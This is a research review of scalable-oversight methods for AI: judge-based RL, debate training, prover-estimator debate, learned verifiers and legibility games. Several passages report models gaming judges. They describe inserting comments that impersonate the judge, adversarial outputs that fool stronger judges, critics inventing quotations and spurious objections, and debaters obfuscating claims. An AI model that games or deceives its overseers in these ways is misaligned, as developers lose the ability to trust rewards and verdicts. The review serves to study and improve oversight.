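Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this effect on competition-style mathematics problems. They had the right answers but kept them out of training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the fixed judge. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share in the model's favour.

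Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Showing the judge two solutions to compare only made the exploitation start sooner. When an answer key replaced the judge, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

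A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training. A second judge may not help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before deciding scored well by writing adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well with the stronger judge that the researchers had treated as the gold standard, and on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark scored by a language model.

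### How debaters first learned to debate

One proposed remedy is debate (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), in which two copies of a model defend different answers and the judge decides between them. Early attempts to train models to debate didn't make judges noticeably more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

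The questions concerned short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. Each debater made two speeches. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned by behaviour cloning from transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4, then debated itself. At each of its turns, the debater being trained wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from each one to the end. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, gave its confidence in each side, and training made the speech with the better average result more likely. The debater therefore learned to reply to its own earlier speeches, including poor ones, which the human transcripts didn't contain.

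The cloned debater won 31% of its debates against other versions of the model, and the final debater won 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the judge was not trained on these debates and the debaters were not rewarded for making it accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model, called a consultant, to argue alone for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The rate at which it persuaded the judge rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To find out why debate did better, the researchers compared four arrangements. The table gives accuracy averaged over the stages of training.

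| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, read separately, with the scores combined | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from judges reading a case for each answer, even when neither side had seen the other's case. Rebuttal seems to have added little, since judges were just as accurate after debates with one speech per side. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about exchanges where later turns depend on earlier ones.

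Training also changed how the speakers quoted the story. The final debater quoted 96% more words from it than the cloned debater. The final consultant quoted about 70% fewer than the cloned consultant, though this figure is uncertain, and almost everything it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. A speech without evidence probably looks weak against an opponent who quotes the story, so empty repetition earns less reward.

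The debaters' gains also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the consultants had learned tricks specific to one judge. That is plausible, but the later results on Arena-Hard show that tricks can also carry over between judges, so agreement between judges doesn't establish that the debaters had learned to argue honestly.

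### What later debate training found

In Kenton and colleagues' version of debate, the same model plays both a generator, which solves the problem, and a critic, which argues against the solution. If the generator receives a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closes 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer.

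This result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. After training, critics prompted to confirm correct solutions attacked nearly everything, just as critics prompted to attack did. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will by default teach players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

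Adding a rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge. It helped when the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its verdicts to 50 words. The generator then became almost as accurate as with the standard judge and no rebuttal. But the rebuttals consisted largely of capital letters, bold type and accusations, and the critics often invented quotations. This is some of the closest evidence on how a model learns to respond when someone challenges its earlier turn before a judge, and the model learned to escalate. The judge was deciding whether the model's answer was right, so conceding an error in that answer would presumably have lost the debate.

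Whether a critic helps also depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without any training. In three pairs, a critic improved the judge's score for sorting right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. Rebuttals again added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

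*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast its title describes, so experiments with AI judges may understate how much debate would help a human judge.

### When neither side can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can also win by splitting a claim into parts that nobody can check. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The debater can claim the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. The opponent knows one of these assertions is false but can't tell which one to challenge.

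*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the opponent's task to avoid this. The prover still splits the claim, but its opponent, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to the parts. To earn more reward, the prover must pick a part whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that part and continues until it reaches a question a person can judge. If one of ten parts is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false, and the prover has no error to point to.

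The guarantee has two halves. With d levels of splitting, an honest prover can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. For any other prover, some estimator can hold the average payoff to at most

Pr[right] / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can shrink by computing more. A high payoff therefore implies that the prover is usually right, much as high verifiability does with a sound verifier.

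The first half requires a prover that can answer every part of its own argument correctly, so it doesn't cover a model that imitates honest provers and sometimes makes mistakes. The argument must also be stable: if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. If a conclusion about a drug is decided by the majority of studies, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all q of its parts, ρ is q, because one false part in a random position is enough to overturn it. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence better than long chains of exact reasoning.

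Even for the drug example, five levels of splitting reduce the honest prover's guaranteed payoff to 1/4,096. η must be much smaller than that, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η². The theorem also assumes that the final human judgments are correct. The July 2026 version corrects an earlier preprint, whose definition of stability didn't support the main theorem.

### A trained verifier has gaps in its data too

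A developer could also train a verifier on examples of right and wrong reasoning, though it would still only judge. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows how many examples are enough when new reasoning resembles the training examples. If the learner chooses among a million candidate verifiers, and one of them is perfect, about 1,700 labelled examples give an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

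That guarantee no longer holds once a model starts using the verdicts. If a model is told that its third step is wrong, it will replace the step and try again until something passes, and the new attempts may look nothing like the training examples. Unlike a sound verifier, a trained one has no error bound that holds for every attempt. In the worst case, learning a verifier that never accepts wrong reasoning takes a number of examples proportional to the number of candidates rather than to the logarithm of that number.

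*Verify to Amplify*, the source of the earlier comparison between cloned and interactively trained verifiers, shows how a cloned verifier's own mistakes create this problem. The gap between the two kinds of verifier is proportional to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of candidate verifiers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of reasoning steps for which the class contains a verifier for every possible pattern of accepting and rejecting them. Knowing the right verdict on some of those steps therefore doesn't determine the verdict on the others.

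A small version of the proof's construction has 100 unusual steps, 30 of them wrong, and at least 80,000 common steps, exactly one of them wrong. The generator, the model whose steps the verifier checks, normally proposes an unusual step one time in 800 and a random common step otherwise. If the verifier ever rejects a correct step, the generator starts proposing the one wrong common step half the time.

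An expert verifier never rejects a correct step, so 10,000 of its transcripts contain no trace of the changed behaviour. They cover only about 12 of the unusual steps and probably omit the wrong common one. A verifier cloned from them has to guess about everything else:

- If it rejects most of the common steps it hasn't seen, it rejects a large share of correct reasoning.
- If it accepts them, and also accepts unseen unusual steps, some of the unusual ones are wrong.
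- If it accepts unseen common steps but rejects unseen unusual ones, it sometimes rejects a correct step. The generator then proposes the hidden wrong step, and the verifier accepts it.

In the last two cases, the cloned verifier accepts a wrong step in at least about one exchange in 3,000, and this rate grows in proportion to the number of unusual steps.

A verifier that trains on exchanges it has shaped can encounter the hidden step during training. Once the expert corrects it, the verifier never accepts that step again. If it also rejects each unusual step until the expert confirms that the step is correct, it makes at most one false acceptance and 70 wrong rejections in all of training. Its false acceptance rate therefore barely depends on the number of unusual steps.

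This is consistent with the horizon-free result that cloning can match interactive methods, because that result counts every departure from the expert as the same kind of error. Both verifiers' error rates grow roughly in proportion to the VC dimension when errors are counted that way. Interaction leaves the total about the same but turns most false acceptances into wrong rejections. That is a large improvement for a user, because a wrong rejection usually means another attempt, while a false acceptance may go unnoticed.

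The generator in this proof is contrived, since it responds to a wrong rejection with exactly the step the verifier can't recognise. But real models do react to unwarranted doubt. The distilled DeepSeek model, for example, abandoned many right answers under questioning. If a judge wrongly rejects a step, the model may replace it with a worse one.

Interactive training doesn't always require an expert present. *Verify to Amplify* points out that a program can label any new step if each problem has only a few correct lines of reasoning and the developer has stored them all. The program checks whether the step continues one of those lines. The counting procedure meets this condition because each formula has exactly one set of true counts. Stored transcripts can then be enough for marking the learner's own exchanges, even if they are inadequate for training by imitation.

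### Does checkable reasoning cost accuracy?

Researchers can also train the prover to write answers that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a prover learns to convince a small verifier of right answers, a "sneaky" prover learns to convince it of wrong ones, and the verifier learns to tell them apart. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained this way solved 60% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. They called the difference a legibility tax.

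*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work between two models. A solver trains only for correctness, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that the verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right, and the solver with the translator got 56.9%. A single prover trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%, though part of that gap may be because it could not reason before writing its proof.

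The design almost guarantees the lack of a tax, since the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. There is little evidence on whether the text became easier to check. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round of training than in the first, and the honest translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. The translator also writes up the 43% of answers that are wrong, so a user still depends on the verifier to reject those. The translator produces a single message and isn't trained to answer questions about it.

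### When can a person act as the verifier?

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when a person questioning a model can have a guarantee like that of an interactive proof. In their protocol, one claim stays fixed while the person makes a series of checks, rejecting the claim at the first failure and accepting it once enough checks have passed. The guarantee requires that each check have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies, and that there be a known limit on how often the person carries out a check wrongly. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't count as a check, because a false claim might survive the explanation every time.

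Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 50 of its requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks requirements at random. If ten are broken, each check passes with probability 0.8, and 14 checks reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to 4.4%. If only one is broken, getting below 5% takes 149 random checks, far more than the 50 needed to check every requirement once. In sum-check, a single false message makes a random check fail almost every time, but ordinary arguments rarely have that property.

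Every check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the organiser misjudges one check in 100 and the model gives an inadequate reply to one question in 100, a correct schedule passes 14 checks only about 75% of the time. The pass rate would be lower if the model's replies got worse as the conversation grew, and the protocol doesn't allow the model to correct a failed reply.

Smaller checks can help if they are sufficiently easier to carry out. In one example, Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with five randomised checks of the claimed product. For the same total effort, the five checks meet the targets for both kinds of error and the direct calculation doesn't. But the researchers assumed how demanding each task would be for a person. Their simulations replaced the human verifier with a second language model, on difficult science and general-knowledge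 questions. The answers this verifier accepted without any revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others, so acceptance without revision isn't a reliable sign of a better answer.
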